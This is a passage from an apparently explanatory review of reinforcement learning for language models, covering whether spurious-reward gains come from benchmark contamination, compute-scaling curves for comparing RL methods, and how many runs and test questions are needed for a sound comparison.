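Wu and colleagues conclude that memorised questions, not strong mathematical ability, explain the success of spurious rewards, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. It uses long arithmetic expressions, which are new to the model but also differ from competition problems in other ways. For example, writing Python without running it helps little with long arithmetic. A random reward could therefore fail on these expressions even if it works elsewhere by strengthening a useful habit such as writing code. New competition questions are a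 better test. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than correctness changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

Two later papers disagree about how much contamination explains the gains from spurious rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes a model of misaligned rewards in which spurious rewards can help even without contamination. It argues that its training problems don't overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this rules out contamination only if that list is complete. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that it links to the recall of memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. This assumes part of the conclusion, because RL could also have fixed some of those answers through better formatting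 or more use of code.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Clipping can make training on a random reward push the model in a particular direction, and earlier training determines whether that direction leads to a better prompt format, a useful habit or a memorised solution. How much each contributes to the reported gains is still uncertain and probably differs between tests.

### Higher ceilings and faster training

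A comparison at one point in training can also rank methods wrongly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, fits each method's validation score to a curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute used, $R_0$ is the score before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how steeply the score rises.

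Suppose two methods start at 20% with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from its starting score to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% and gets halfway after 4,000. The first leads by 40% to 30% at 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 60% to 58% at 16,000, and its advantage keeps growing. Someone who compared them only at 1,000 GPU-hours would therefore choose the method that does worse in long runs.

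Khatri and colleagues found that loss averaging, advantage normalisation and problem order mainly affect how fast a model improves. The choice of loss function could change the ceiling, the score at which improvement levels off, and CISPO and GSPO both reached higher ceilings than DAPO's loss. A curve fitted to early training predicted the later scores of a 100,000 GPU-hour run well. They estimated from three repeated runs that a ceiling is uncertain by about 2 points, so smaller differences mean little. They measured scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the results are weaker evidence about performance on other tasks.

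*Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared popular techniques in one software framework and found that the benefit of many depends on the starting model. Giving every token equal weight helped base models but did little for instruction-tuned ones. Combining equal token weights with a standard deviation computed over the whole batch beat both GRPO and DAPO. The experiments used Qwen3 models, so the findings may not carry over to other model families.

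### Comparisons that could settle a claim

Smaller claimed gains take more training runs to verify. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$ and the true gain is $d$, a test with the usual 5% threshold needs about $16s^2/d^2$ runs per method to detect the gain 80% of the time. With $s = 3$ points, a 3-point gain takes 16 runs of each method. One run in Shao and colleagues' setup took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so comparing two methods would take 32 runs and more than 6,000 GPU-hours. A 9-point gain needs only about two runs of each method, although two runs are too few to estimate $s$. Most developers can't repeat a very large run, but they can repeat smaller ones and check whether the result holds as the model grows.

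A fair comparison also gives each method the same amount of compute and tuning. The total should include answers that a method generates and then discards, as dynamic sampling does, and the failed runs used to find its settings. Plotting accuracy against total compute is more informative than against training steps, because steps can use very different amounts of compute. The zero-mismatch study is a good example of how to test a cause. Its main runs differ only in the inference engine, and its appendix repeats the GRPO comparison with other seeds, another dataset and Llama models.

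Two easy controls for claims about a new reward are a training run with random rewards and the untrained model with its best prompt. If the new reward barely beats them, the gain is weak evidence for the reward. Test questions should be newly generated or written after the model's training data was collected, and coding tests should also be audited. The test also needs enough questions, since 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy give a standard error of 1.6 points.

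For translation, summaries and conversation, metric interference can inflate scores even on new questions. Human raters who don't know which system wrote each text can provide an independent check if they see everything they need to judge it. Detecting a real preference of 55% to 45% takes roughly 800 independent comparisons, several times as many as some of the translation studies collected.
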